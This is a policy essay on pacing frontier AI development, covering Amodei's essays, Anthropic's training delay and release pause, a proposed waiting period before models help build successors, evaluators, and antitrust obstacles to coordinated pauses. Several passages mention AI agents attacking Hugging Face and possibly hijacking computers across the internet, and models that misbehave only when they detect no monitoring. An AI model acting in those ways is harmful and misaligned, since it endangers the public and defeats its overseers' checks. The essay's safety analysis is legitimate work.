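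Amodei's first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, gave two reasons for slowing down now. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

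The essay proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

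Altman and Musk endorsed the plan the same day, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence later backed measures similar to the plan's first step. Amodei welcomes the White House's move to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. But Anthropic had committed only to the first step, which does not slow anyone down. Evaluators can check whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down only if the company has made one.

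### What Anthropic delayed in November

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, and journalists disagreed about what he had announced. CyberScoop reported a six-week delay to the release of Anthropic's latest model. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also focused on releases. But *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) linked the six weeks to training.

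The six weeks concern training. The essay describes three separate measures, which the reports partly ran together:

- **Training.** Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model (the main training run) from November to January. The purpose, in Amodei's words as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), was to "improve the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment".
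- **Release.** It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. This pause has no stated length.
- **Internal deployment.** It limited its own use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

Unlike OpenAI's pause in September, Anthropic's training delay was not a response to an incident. Amodei said that Anthropic could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according to CyberScoop, so its length may depend on progress as well as the date. However, he did not say what would satisfy the company, so outsiders will find it hard to tell in January whether Anthropic has met its own standard or lowered it.

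Anthropic has at least assigned staff to the problem, as Irving recommends. Nolan reports that it had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others. They include several of its most senior capabilities research leaders, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

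But Anthropic's delay did not stop capability research. In a footnote, Amodei wrote that smaller experiments would continue and would let the company make up "some (but far from all) of the delay". The stricter version of Irving's pause, by contrast, would cover small experiments too.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) cites a model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, which suggests that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland, who belongs to the group, thinks this is a slight underestimate.

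Both could be right, because a company can lose customers by releasing a model six weeks late without delaying dangerous capabilities by nearly as long. Those capabilities also depend on research that continues in the meantime and on larger computers that the company will have later anyway. The forecast is uncertain, but even if it is wrong by a factor of five, dangerous capabilities would be delayed by about two weeks at most.

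### Waiting before a model helps to build the next

Anthropic also announced an experiment that could slow progress more than the training delay. After it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research meant to make future models more capable. The company can use the time to study the model before the model influences its successor.

Amodei wants Congress to impose a longer wait on the whole industry, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend substantially. He presents this as a way to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors with no human involvement or understanding. Companies have used AI for years to filter data and speed up calculations on their chips, so a ban on all AI help with AI research would forbid much ordinary work. A waiting period would not require anyone to decide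 which kinds of help are dangerous.

Lifland estimates how much each version would postpone two milestones.

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

A waiting period slows AI development more than a single delay because it applies to every new model and so delays each model's contribution to the next. The estimates for the longer wait assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, an assumption Lifland calls generous. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could try to avoid the wait by making many small upgrades, none significant on its own, so a law would have to count their combined effect.

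Some failures have also gone unnoticed for much longer than 14 days. Anthropic's biological weapons filters, for example, failed to cover contractors' chats for almost a year. In two weeks, researchers could catch a model that misbehaves often, but probably not one that misbehaves rarely or only when it detects no monitoring. The wait ends after 14 days whatever the researchers find, unless the company extends it. As it stands, the wait is a best-practice measure that makes people more likely to notice that a model is too dangerous.

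### Evaluators and the power to stop

Anthropic's embedded evaluators include METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Under the September plan, they also report incidents and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. Amodei said published reports are not enough, even ones hundreds of pages long, because "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

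That makes evaluators useful for an adequacy duty, because the company no longer controls all the evidence. But the plan does not let them stop a model. An evaluator who concludes that the risk is 1% can report it, but the company can still go ahead.

Amodei's second essay proposes a federal law that would let the government block the training, internal use or release of a frontier model if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use one internally, and government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models. This would be much stricter than any AI law now in force in the United States, and much closer to the German rule for reactors.

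He also considers two ways to pace the whole industry: limiting the computing power that companies may use for AI research and development, and blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers blocking models because it rewards companies for making their models safer. Lifland prefers limiting computing power, arguing that the science of risk assessment is so immature that officials could not decide whether to block a model without making contested judgement calls. Lifland still wants the government to have the power to block models.

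Amodei's preferred rule is an adequacy duty, so it has the same problem of proving whether safeguards are sufficient. A limit on computing power avoids that problem, since officials can count chips and hours far more easily than they can estimate a 0.1% risk. But it would slow a developer with excellent safeguards as much as one with none, and it would allow a dangerous model that needed little computing power. A government could reasonably use the limit to slow development while it learns how to apply the stricter test.

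### Agreements between competitors

*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier paper from the research group GovAI, sets out four versions of a scheme in which developers stop when tests reveal dangerous capabilities:

1. Developers pause voluntarily, under pressure from the public.
2. Developers agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions.
3. They all use the same auditor, and agree to pause if any one company's model fails its tests.
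4. The law requires developers to run the tests and pause.

The paper describes the idea as promising but identifies antitrust law as a major obstacle, especially for the second and third versions, which require competitors to agree to hold back products. Amodei also wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

A good motive may not be enough to defend such an agreement. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerously cheap engineering. AI developers could argue that their case is different because they would be limiting a hazard rather than prices, but relying on that argument would be risky. Users have already sued four companies over their public statements about pacing.

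Antitrust law generally leaves a company free to pause alone, and rivals that independently decide to do the same have made no agreement. This favours Irving's plan over a conditional promise, since a public offer to stop if competitors stop could look like an invitation to collude. In 2010 the truck rental company U-Haul settled federal charges that it had invited a competitor to raise prices, partly through its chairman's remarks on a call with investors. A safety pause is very different from a price rise, but a cautious company lawyer would probably still prefer an announcement with no conditions.

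A law could remove the obstacle by requiring every developer to slow down. It would not bind companies in China, but Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that it would slow them too, because they would have worse American models and algorithms to copy or steal.

### Whether a developer can hold back alone

In 2026, OpenAI stopped a training run, and Anthropic postponed one, paused releases and limited its own use of a model, all without waiting for a treaty. These events disprove the claim that no company can hold back alone, but they don't settle whether one can do so for long enough to matter.

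Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after it announced the delay. This is weak evidence that investors reward restraint. They may have been reacting to rumours that weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to break encryption, or they may have expected the delay to be brief. But the rise counts against the claim that a newly public company cannot postpone a model without losing its investors.

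Rivals' reactions are harder to judge. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI also wants to pace development. According to Constantin, the day before Anthropic's announcement, Google DeepMind had credited Gemini's latest advance to self-improvement. Neither is evidence that Anthropic's delay has changed what a competitor does, and a few days is too soon to expect any.

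Sceptics think a longer pause by the leading companies would do harm. Decker (2026) argues in *Three Points on AI Safety* that trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take bigger risks. (Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says the views are independent.) Decker thinks companies need a lead and some market power to afford costly precautions, including delays in risky situations. This is an argument against leaders stopping now and permanently, but it supports short delays, because a lead reduces risk only if the company uses it for safety.

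A related argument is that a company can delay only a few times, so it should save its delays for more dangerous models. That would be more convincing if developers could reliably tell when their models had become that dangerous. Anthropic has already had trouble deciding whether its models had crossed the threshold for automating research.

Lifland thinks the delays so far are much too short. On this view, making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international agreement. If that failed because China was determined to race, Lifland would want development to resume as slowly as it could without letting China win. Irving's pause has the same structure but applies to companies rather than countries.

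If Lifland is right about how many years are needed, a developer could bring the model in the worked case down to 0.1% only by waiting long enough to lose its lead. The restraint of 2026 did little to test the second claim, because no leading company has yet held back long enough to fall clearly behind. But that restraint does make the race argument harder to use as a general excuse. A developer that can wait six weeks has to explain why it could not wait twelve, with evidence about its rivals and about what it would do with the extra time.

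Anthropic will face that question in January. By then its competitors will have had six weeks to catch up, so extending the delay would set the company back more than starting it did.
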